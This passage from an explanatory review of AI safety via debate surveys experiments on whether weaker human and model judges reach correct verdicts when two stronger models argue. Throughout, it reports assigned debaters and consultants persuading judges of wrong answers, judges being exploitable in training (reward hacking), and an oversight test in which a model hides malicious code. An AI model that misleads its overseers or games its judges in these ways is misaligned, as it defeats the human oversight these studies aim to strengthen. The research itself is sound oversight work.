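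### Better debaters, different judges

A more persuasive debater might help the judge or might just be better at misleading. To find out, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying skill from several models and had them argue against one another, with each taking both sides of every question. They turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a debater rated *E*₁ should beat one rated *E*₂ with probability

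1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

The main GPT-4-Turbo debater had a rating of 141 and a GPT-3.5 debater had −60, so the GPT-4-Turbo debater should win about 76% of debates between them. Calculating the ratings requires only the judge's verdicts, not an answer key.

Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more skilled ones. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, judges were more accurate with the higher-rated debaters. In consultancy, however, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, and consultants with the wrong answer improved more than those with the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models good at defending true answers and poor at defending false ones, which left them more room to improve at the latter. In a debate,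 a model that is better at defending a false answer also faces a more skilled opponent.

The researchers then gave the same debates to two other model judges, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the three, but all of them judged better when the debaters were stronger. Better judge models gained a lot from debate but very little from consultancy.

People also judged less accurately when the debaters were weaker. However, they did about equally well with a Claude 2.1 debater rated 79 and the GPT-3.5 debater rated −60, even though the Claude debater was much more persuasive to model judges. Models and people are evidently persuaded by somewhat different things, which is a problem for using model judges as a cheap substitute for human ones.

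These results come from debaters that picked the best of up to 32 drafts or revised a draft after criticism. Training a debater on thousands of verdicts would exploit any weakness in the judge much more.

### Confidence, questions and extra rounds

Accuracy is more useful if the judge knows when to doubt a verdict. Khan and colleagues' human judges were, if anything, underconfident after a debate. When the researchers discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. The model judges were overconfident. Some reversed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, and in some of these cases they were more than 98% confident both times. The researchers had to run every debate in both orders to cancel out the effect of answer order.

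Human judges are sometimes overconfident, though. Michael and colleagues found that judges who were at least 95% sure at the end of a debate between humans were right only 88% of the time.

Combining several people's verdicts on the same question also improved accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' debates, accuracy reached as much as 98% with six votes weighted by confidence. The judges never spoke to each other, so this result supports combining votes but doesn't show what discussion would add.

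Letting judges ask questions made no difference to people's accuracy in debates and slightly reduced that of model judges. Khan and colleagues were surprised, since a question lets the judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. One possible reason is that the opponent has read the story and already knows where to press, while the judge has to guess. (These were questions to advocates. Jurors, where courts allow it, put theirs to witnesses.)

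Extra rounds didn't help model judges either, and they were most accurate after one or two. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), where the debaters were trained to win, judges were also just as accurate with one turn as with two.

These findings help to explain why debate failed in 2022 and worked afterwards. Michael and colleagues hid the story, allowed questions and removed the limit on rounds, all at once. If questions and rounds matter little, hiding the story is the most likely reason for the improvement. But removing the limit on rounds may also have helped, because human debaters who expect another round may be more careful about what they claim.

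Khan and colleagues found little benefit from debate when nothing was hidden from the judge. They tested it on ten sets of questions with GPT-4 as both judge and debater, and on nine of them the judge did worse than GPT-4 did without a debate. Claude 2, a weaker judge, gained nothing from hearing GPT-4 debate either. Kenton and colleagues' later experiments fit this pattern, with debate most useful where the judge couldn't read the article.

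### Why the results depend on verified quotes

Khan and colleagues warn that if a judge can't see the story and has no way to verify claims about it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of events in which that answer was right. The opponent would object, but the judge would have no way to choose between two confident accounts.

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotes contributed by having GPT-4-Turbo judge debates and consultancies that contained only arguments, only quotes, or both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone and highest with quotes alone. Adding arguments to the quotes made the judge less accurate because it gave the side with the wrong answer more opportunity to explain away the evidence. They kept the arguments anyway, because a bare list of quotes is unnatural for a person to read.

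This is close to what Parrish and colleagues found with people in 2022, when excerpts helped judges but adding arguments did not help further. In both sets of results, which had looked contradictory, most of the benefit came from the evidence. Of the human judges Khan and colleagues surveyed, 81% likewise said they relied mostly on quotes.

Consultants had the same quoting tool, but their judges did far worse, so quotes alone can't fully explain debate's benefit. It seems to require both an opponent who knows the text and a way to prove what the text contains.

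Reliable quote checking is hard to provide. The tool could do it because the story was short, fixed and complete. Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need other kinds of proof, such as experimental data in physics. They also note that a model may know things that it can't cite and no tool can easily check. Their results provide little evidence about debates over that kind of knowledge. Even with the tool, model judges sometimes believed quotes marked as unverified, although the researchers had told them not to.

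### How much of the source does a judge need?

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, October 2026) tested the effect of withholding the source, without any debaters. Model judges looked for errors in text, with and without the source that the text was supposed to follow. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say. A judge that saw only this reply checked it three times and found nothing wrong. When it could also see the passages, it pointed to one that gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot. The reply is cautious and well written, and even a very intelligent judge could not detect the mistake without seeing that passage.

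The researchers compared three models as judges on 1,100 claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it does not flag, so guessing scores 50%. Without the source document, the judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7%. With it, they scored between 77.5% and 79.5%. Showing a judge the document clearly helped more than paying for a better judge. The worst judge with the document beat the best one without it by almost 19 points, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. However, the three models cover a narrow range of ability, and a judge that knows the subject can sometimes spot a false claim without the document.

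In a test with 166 answers, researchers showed a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the errors that human annotators had marked, compared with 92.7% when it saw the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which was enough to miss the target the researchers had set in advance. When the judge saw only the other 89% of the source, false alarms nearly tripled.

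This makes it less surprising that judges in the human debates did well after seeing 3.5% of a story. But Kumar and colleagues chose sentences for relevance, whereas debaters choose them to win. Poorly chosen text can mislead a judge. When the researchers gave the judge a source from a different question, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one.

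## What happens when the judge is a weaker model?

A judge who can't see a story needs the debaters to supply facts, while a judge who sees the whole question but reasons poorly needs an explanation it can follow. This gap in reasoning ability is closer to the problem debate is meant to solve, because future AI systems will presumably out-reason their human supervisors, whatever documents the supervisors can read. Experiments with weaker models as judges have found smaller and less reliable benefits from debate than experiments that hid a text from the judge.

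### The same debaters with and without a hidden article

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of gap with the same debaters on nine tasks. Each task had 128 questions, posed as a choice between a right and a wrong answer. In three tasks, only the debaters could read the source text, which was a QuALITY story, a Wikipedia passage, or an expert's explanation of a very hard science question. In five others, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These covered general exam questions, school mathematics, formal logic, popular misconceptions, and the same hard science questions without the explanations. The ninth task had college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

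Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, so one judge was as capable as the debaters. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the questions with images. All four models are long out of date, and the differences between them are more informative than their scores. The table compares each judge's unaided accuracy with its accuracy after a three-round debate.

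| Judge | Article hidden | Nothing hidden (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On questions based on an article, every judge did best when it could read the article. Even Gemma 7B did better with the article than with a debate about it between two copies of a much stronger model.

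When nothing was hidden from the judges, only GPT-3.5 gained from debate. If debate had no effect, a difference as large as its gain would arise by chance about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence because four judges were tested, and the chance that at least one would show such a difference by luck is roughly 14% if the tests are independent. On the questions with images, Gemini Pro 1.5 did about as well with debate as without.

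Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself and so was no weaker than the debaters. They regard the two judges between them in capability as the best indication of how debate would work in practice, and debate helped those two little or not at all.

They also looked at 24 debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5 reached the wrong verdict. Half were about logic problems, and in 11 of those 12 the judge itself made a logical error. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't use this. Better quotes might have prevented most of the wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debates, but a better debater does little to help a judge that can't follow the right objection when it is given one.

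The other 12 debates were about popular misconceptions. Half of the errors in them came from ambiguous questions, which the dishonest debater read in a way that made its answer defensible. In one more case, nobody could have settled the question without looking something up.

Simple changes to the procedure did not help. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and showing them six worked examples made no significant difference. Asking them to reason in writing before giving a verdict either lowered their accuracy or had no clear effect. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this led judges to rely on their own reasoning and ignore the debaters', which was better. They add that developers train and test models mainly on answering questions, so judging a debate may be unfamiliar to them. Training models to judge debates might improve the results, but they did not try it.

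### When the model chooses its own side

A model that people consult in practice would normally give its own answer rather than argue for an assigned one. Kenton and colleagues therefore also studied open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for its own choice, and open debate, in which one debater argues for its own choice and the opponent has to argue the other side. For both, they reused existing conversations in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly.

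The model chose the right answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions without one, and 71% of the questions with images. In open consultancies, judges were about as likely to accept its choice when it was wrong as when it was right.

Debate made the judges reject the model's wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected some of its correct ones. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If it is right 84% of the time, it makes more than five correct choices for every wrong one, so losing one percentage point of accuracy on the correct choices cancels a gain of five points on the wrong ones. At 71%, the same loss cancels a gain of only about two and a half points.

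When there was a hidden article, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy on all the tasks therefore depended heavily on the rule that made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

Someone who just wants an answer may do best to agree with a model that is usually right and not deceptive. In training, though, a judge that approves whatever answer the model would already give rewards its mistakes along with its correct answers, and gives the model no incentive to correct them. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important for a judge to notice when the stronger model is wrong, and debate was clearly better for that.

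### Five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) went further and let both debaters choose their position. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem. Another copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees. Each argues for its view, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Since neither setup makes a model defend an answer it thinks is wrong, any difference between them comes from adding the critic.

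The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test where the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle solution had to match the right grid exactly. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution.

Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because most of the proposed solutions were correct. If 80 out of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them is 80% accurate and completely useless. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on the two possible verdicts. For each verdict, the F1 score is

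F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *f* + *m*)

where *h* is how often the judge gave that verdict correctly, *f* is how often it gave it wrongly, and *m* is how often it should have given it but did not. The judge that approves everything scores 160/180, or 0.89, for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44. A perfect judge scores 1.

The table shows the effect of adding a critic. A gain of 14 points means macro-F1 rose by 0.14. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts for which it had done its own checking.

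| Stronger model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from the critic | Judge checked: without critic, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | None clear (1.4) | 82%, 31% |
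| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | None clear (−0.2) | 67%, 53% |

The critic helped three of the five judges, mostly by stopping them from approving wrong solutions. With Gemini, for example, the judge wrongly approved 18.3% of all solutions after a consultancy and 8.3% after a debate. Wrongful rejections hardly changed. Reducing wrongful approvals is useful for training because approving a wrong solution teaches a model to produce more like it, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

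The first result in the table is probably too high. The judge's prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer and construct its own test of the solution. When Elasky and colleagues removed those instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did much better in consultancies and about the same in debates, which reduced the gain to 7.3 points. The sceptical instructions seem to have encouraged the judge to invent faults. In one debate, the proposer and the critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge rejected it because of a bug that a line in the program prevented.

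The benefit did not come simply from giving the judge more to read. On the programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own solution. The Qwen3.5-35B judge did no better than with one consultant, and the Qwen3-4B judge did worse.

### Checking a criticism or just hearing it

Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairs that gained from debate and those that did not. One was that in the three pairs that gained, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic paired with Qwen3-4B was better by only 0.7 points. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone was not enough for debate to help.

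Successful judges also checked the criticism against the problem, while unsuccessful ones summarised it and then believed or disbelieved it without checking it.

One programming task shows how checking helps. The program receives a number of nodes, *n*, and a required total, *s*, and must build a tree, a structure in which every node except the first hangs from another node. To get the total, count each node together with all the nodes below it, then add up these counts. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, when all the other nodes hang directly from the first. With three nodes, that gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The proposer's program mistakenly used *n* as the minimum, so it would try to build a three-node tree with a total of 3.

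Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples that came with the problem and one trivial case, found no mistakes, and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge rederived it, tried three nodes with a total of 3, and rejected the program. The judge only had to do a small calculation once the critic had told it where to look, much like the judge who divides 51 by 3 in the debate about prime numbers. It didn't have to be able to write a correct program or even think of the right test.

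The gpt-oss judge failed at an equally small task. A program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the right answer was 1. The critic correctly identified the failure on zero, although it got the printed number wrong. The judge then drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which did not exist in the program, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

This judge had checked its work in 82% of its correct verdicts after a consultancy, but in only 31% after a debate. A critic's presence seems to have led it to check less often. The percentages come from another model, Claude Opus, which classified samples of the transcripts, and no person verified its classifications. But if Claude Opus had been consistently too strict or too lenient, that would not produce such a large drop for one judge and none for another.

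Both differences appeared in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. A judge gains little from checking a critic with no more knowledge than its own. But the example with zero shows that a judge can also miss a correct objection that is easy to test.

Kenton and colleagues found that written reasoning did not help judges, which seems to conflict with this. The most likely explanation is that the judges were different. A model that reasons badly may do worse when it relies on its own reasoning, while the better judges of 2026 could usually carry out the check the critic suggested. Elasky and colleagues' two unsuccessful judges also made more reasoning errors when they did try to check.

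How easily a judge can check an objection also depends on the subject. Critics objected to correct solutions in 3% to 11% of the programming debates but in less than 2% of the puzzle debates. An invented rule for a puzzle soon conflicts with one of the example grids, but a judge that reads a program without running it can find an invented account of what it does convincing.

In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict after the critic's opening statement as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, so a single criticism was usually enough. This agrees with Kenton and colleagues' results for one and three rounds, but it may not hold when debaters learn from the verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that a weaker judge was easier to exploit during training and that an additional round of debate could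 make up for this.

### How wide can the gap be?

If debate is to work with much more capable systems, it matters how quickly it fails as the judge falls behind the debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast this from debates among 13 models. They gave each model separate Elo ratings as a judge and as a debater, and compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The debates used 20 questions from each of four sets, and the judge could not see any accompanying article.

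On three of the four sets, more capable models were better judges. Debaters' ratings hardly changed with their general ability, as one would expect when both sides of a debate improve together. Engels and colleagues consider this promising because it suggests that a good judge might cope with very persuasive debaters.

Their forecast for large gaps is less encouraging. It allows for a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. With a gap of 400 points between the first supervisor and the final model, people would prefer the final model's answer about 91% of the time. They estimate that supervision across that gap succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate and 9% to 14% of the time in the other three tests, including one in which a model hides malicious code in a program. A judge can win half of its debates by guessing,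 so 51.7% is barely better than chance. Guessing almost never works in the other tests, which is the only reason debate looks far better.

The forecast is also an extrapolation. The general ratings of the models in the study ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 400 points apart. And the forecast is about how often the judge is right, which is different from how much debate helps. A judge nearly as capable as the debaters may be right because it already knew the answer.

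### Does debate help most when the gap is moderate?

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not much weaker. The change in a judge's accuracy can be written as

(1 − *a*)*c* − *am*

where *a* is the judge's unaided accuracy, *c* is the share of its wrong answers that debate corrects, and *m* is the share of its right answers that debate turns into wrong ones. A judge that is right 90% of the time by itself gains only if *c* is more than nine times *m*. For a judge that is right half the time, *c* only has to be larger than *m*. A weaker judge therefore has more to gain, but it may also be less able to follow a correction, which lowers *c*, and easier to mislead, which raises *m*. If these problems become severe enough for very weak judges, the benefit will be greatest somewhere in the middle.

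Kenton and colleagues' results follow this pattern when nothing is hidden from the judge. They show losses for the weakest and strongest judges and a small gain for one of the two in between. But the results cover only four judges, and one of the two middle results could easily be zero.

The best evidence that debate helps less when the gap between judge and debaters is narrow comes from a test by Elasky and colleagues. They gave the transcripts of programming debates that Qwen3.5-35B had judged to Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had written them. The gain from having a critic fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge's macro-F1 was about the same as the weaker judge's after a debate (0.84 compared with 0.83), but much higher after a consultancy (0.81 compared with 0.69), because it could already find most of what the critic would have pointed out. Since only the judge changed, this is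 a cleaner test than comparing different pairs of models. Debate still slightly helped a judge equal to the debaters here, whereas it harmed the equal judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. With the simpler instructions, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

There is less evidence that debate fails because a gap is too wide. Gemma 7B is one example. Carro and colleagues also tested three small open models, and all three became less accurate after a debate, although the drop was statistically clear for only one. However, their lay judges, who were presumably the furthest behind the debaters, became more accurate. Carro and colleagues call the gap explanation tentative because they did not deliberately vary the gap. Their results for two other judges are hard to reconcile with it. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were both right about 85% of the time before the debate, so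 if the gap is measured by unaided accuracy, it was about the same for both. After the debate, GPT-5.2 was right 90% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 79%, though Claude's drop was not quite statistically significant.

The five pairs in Elasky and colleagues' main experiment don't show a peak in the middle either. The gaps in the share of problems each model could solve alone were 8.5, 8.7, 13, 32 and 50 percentage points. Debate helped at 8.5, 32 and 50, and had no clear effect at 8.7 and 13. The comparison is rough, because the two largest gaps were on puzzles and the others on programming. But even among the programming pairs, debate produced a gain of 14 points at a gap of 8.5 and hardly any at 8.7.

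Much of the difficulty is that each study measures the gap differently. Kenton and colleagues ranked judges by their general capabilities, Engels and colleagues used people's votes on chatbots, and Carro and colleagues used published test results. Elasky and colleagues compared how well the critic and the judge could recognise a correct solution. The choice of measure can reverse how a result is interpreted. Of the three programming judges, Qwen3-4B was the furthest behind its debater at solving problems, so its failure could be attributed to too wide a gap. But it was almost as good as its critic at recognising correct solutions, which would mean the gap was too narrow.

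A judge's general capability may therefore be the wrong thing to look at. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of their experiments, that debate helped once the judge was above a threshold of capability. That threshold can't simply be the ability to solve the problem, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight by itself, yet gained as much from debate as a judge that could solve two-thirds of its programming tasks. The judge needs to be good at checking a specific objection, and the critic needs to notice things that the judge would miss.

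When the story is hidden from the judge, even a very capable judge still needs the debaters to tell it what the story says. This may be why better judge models gained more from debate in Khan and colleagues' experiments, whereas a better judge gained less on programming tasks where it could see everything. When nothing is hidden, a better judge can use criticism more effectively but also needs it less.

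Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both requirements on a small sample of problems with known answers before relying on debate for a new kind of task. The critic should be better than the unaided judge at telling which solutions are correct, and the transcripts should show the judge checking the critic's objections. If either test fails, they don't expect more rounds of debate to help.

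## How do lay people judge AI debates, alone and in groups?

In the experiments with hidden stories, most of the human judges were experienced debaters or had passed a trial period, which is not how courts choose jurors. More recent experiments have used ordinary adults from online recruitment sites, and one also had the judges vote and talk in groups.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 lay people on ten scientific and technological topics that few people follow closely, such as nuclear fusion, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. Each person first chose between two general claims, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. About half chose the false claim, and where necessary the researchers dropped people at random to keep the two groups similar in size. Each person then picked one of two narrower statements on the topic and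 rated their confidence. Most then read a debate about those statements between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words per side, and answered again.

In a debate about US policy in the 1970s, the first debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and argued that an American ban on supersonic flights had kept it off profitable routes. The second, whose instructions required it to argue as if supersonic aircraft had never worked, wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had never heard of Concorde couldn't check which account was true, because the debate had no verified quotes and the rules forbade looking anything up.

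### How much did debate help?

In the main experiment, 92 judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. If debate had no effect, a change this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, after correcting for the number of tests. Another 232 people read debates in the same way and then had a discussion. Their answers before the discussion test the same thing, and the table combines the two groups.

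| What the judges did | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Read a debate (main experiment) | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Read a debate, before talking to other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Read a debate, before talking to two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
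| All who read a debate | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 |

The 16-point gain in the main experiment is probably an overestimate. Its judges happened to start with the lowest accuracy of the three groups, and someone who is right 41% of the time can get to 50% by ignoring the debate and guessing. Across all three groups, the gain was ten points. If guessing explained that gain, judges would have changed right answers to wrong ones about as often as the reverse. Instead, they corrected 58 wrong answers and lost 25 right ones, and a split that uneven would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Debate therefore helped these judges, but they still got about two in five questions wrong.

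People judged about as well after a consultancy as before it, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in the main debate experiment. The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than the evidence that debate helps at all, because only 80 people took part in a consultancy. The difference in improvement between them and the 324 debate judges would arise by chance about one time in ten.

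Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned anything beyond the statement under debate. After reading about the American ban, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The 89 people in this version were right 50.6% of the time on the first question and 58.4% on the second. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the margin of error on the second figure runs from 49% to 67%, so there may have been no benefit.

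Some of the "wrong" answers may not have been wrong. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject expert checked them. In the supersonic example, they scored as false the statement that the United States paid for exploratory research into supersonic airliners and then gave up on the idea. That is close to what happened, since Congress cut off funding for an American supersonic airliner in 1971. A judge who knew this history could reasonably have picked the false statement.

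### Detective stories

Lay judges did even worse with detective stories. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate about a short mystery without seeing the mystery itself. One model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges were right about half the time, as they would have been by guessing. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical technique meant to sway the judge, which moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. But the 72 people who read a debate without any such technique were also right only about half the time.

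The innocent suspect was a strong decoy because the researchers chose the one readers of the original mystery had suspected most. No group of judges read the full stories, so the results can't be compared with the accuracy of fully informed judges, and even people who read every word might get some of these mysteries wrong.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage of speaking first. But there were only four stories, and the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the two stories in which that debater spoke first may have been easier. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% on those two stories, and 51% and 29% on the other two.

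People whose explanations relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. This difference comes almost entirely from a story about a stolen necklace, in which heel marks were the important clue. In a story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, so relying on it may not be good advice for judges in general.

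The two experiments support different conclusions about whether to trust a confident judge. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts given with at least 85% confidence, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but this excluded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts. In the detective stories, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Perhaps some people in the first experiment knew something about the topic, whereas nobody could have known who the thief was in the detective stories.

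Both results are far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues' practised judges achieved with verified quotes. In the newer experiments, people could not check either side's account. No experiment has yet given untrained lay judges the same debates with and without verified quotes, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the quotes and how much from the judges.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

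Jurors are supposed to arrive without a view of the case, but a debate judge often has a prior belief about the answer. In Carro and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among people who had chosen the true general claim, and from 20% to 44% among those who had chosen the false one. The second group gained more but had much more room to improve, and neither change was statistically clear by itself. In every version of the experiment, people who began with the false claim stayed below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

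In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied COVID-19, a subject on which people hold stronger views. They screened 650 people to find 34 with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics. These people judged claims such as "homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones". Two copies of GPT-4o argued over each claim for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could ask them questions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. This is firmer evidence that debate is better than consultancy for lay judges, although each person judged several claims, so the sessions were not independent.

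Debate made both sceptics and people with mainstream beliefs about seven percentage points more accurate. Rahman and colleagues instead compare accuracy after a debate with accuracy after a consultancy, and report a benefit of 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs and five for sceptics. These benefits differ because consultancy made people with mainstream beliefs less accurate (63% to 56%) and sceptics more accurate (59% to 64%).

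The experiment is a weaker test of prior beliefs than it appears, because people's general views about COVID-19 had little to do with whether they judged these particular claims correctly. Before the debates, sceptics were right 62% of the time and the others 64%. The equivalent gap in Carro and colleagues' experiment was more than 40 percentage points.

A single consultant swayed people easily. Judges who were wrong at first ended up right 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer. Judges who were right at first stayed right only 49% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. An opponent helped people keep correct answers. Among those with mainstream beliefs, judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates.

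Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability a judge gives and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after listening to a consultant they would have done better to put every answer at 50%.

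Strongly held mistakes were harder to correct. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers people had given with low confidence and 33% of those given with high confidence. Carro and colleagues found that people with less initial confidence gained slightly more, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Knowing what the AI thinks

A judge may also lean towards an answer because an AI system has endorsed it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this as a case of the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They told 192 people that a model was usually but not always right, and let them question it about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers, which is similar to a one-round debate. This half was right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could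 easily be chance. The model was right on 75% of the questions, so people would have done at least as well by always agreeing with it.

On the questions that the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. But the result is consistent with what Kenton and colleagues found with model judges, which detected a stronger model's mistakes more often when an opponent argued against that model.

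In a second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then did about 20 minutes of online research. By the end they had become more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong and even when the researchers offered $15 for each correct response. Recchia and colleagues think people found support for some part of the answer and became more confident in all of it. Misleading search results could have had the same effect. To rule this out, the study would have needed a large group that did the research without seeing the model's answer, but it had only ten such people. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else.

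Most debate experiments avoid this problem by assigning the sides, so the judge can't tell which answer the model would have given. Outside an experiment, a judge might well know or guess which answer the model would give, and lean towards it before the debate starts.

### Voting and talking

Carro and colleagues tested two ways of combining lay people's judgements. For the first, after the experiment ended, they formed 72 groups of three from people who had read about the same statements. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the latter was the highest final accuracy of any procedure they tried with people. But the weighting made little difference, since 47 groups were right after the debate instead of 45.

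These groups reuse answers from the people in the table, so their results are not new evidence that debate works. Their small advantage over individuals is also unsurprising. If three judges are each right 59% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 63% of the time.

Voting often failed to correct a mistake that most of the group shared. When at least two of the three members had started with the false general claim, the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time, compared with 86% when at least two had started with the true one.

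For the second method, 127 people read the debate and then discussed the question in small groups. They chatted by text for three to ten minutes while a researcher encouraged everyone to take part. Six people changed from a wrong answer to a right one and seven changed from right to wrong, so accuracy stayed at about 62%. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 people each talked to two models that argued for opposite statements. Their accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could easily be chance, and their confidence also rose by five points.

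This is weak evidence about juries because the discussions were very short and the participants didn't have to reach a joint verdict. They had also all read the same 600 or so words, so they had little to tell one another.

The researchers also made panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and instructed some copies to hold the true general belief and others the false one. Each belief had the majority in half of the panels, so overall accuracy was bound to be close to 50%, and which judges changed their minds is more informative. In panels of three, judges in the minority after the debate switched 25% of the time, and those in the majority 8%. When the panel had to reach agreement, the figures were 54% and 5%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Minority judges with the right answer switched somewhat more often than those with the wrong one, although that difference may be due to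 chance.

Discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%. Accuracy fell from 51% to 48% on panels of seven copies of the same model. The mixed panels also had prompts describing judges of different religions, genders and political views, so it's unclear whether the variety of models or of descriptions was responsible. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven made no clear difference to their final accuracy.

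### Why did people gain when most models did not?

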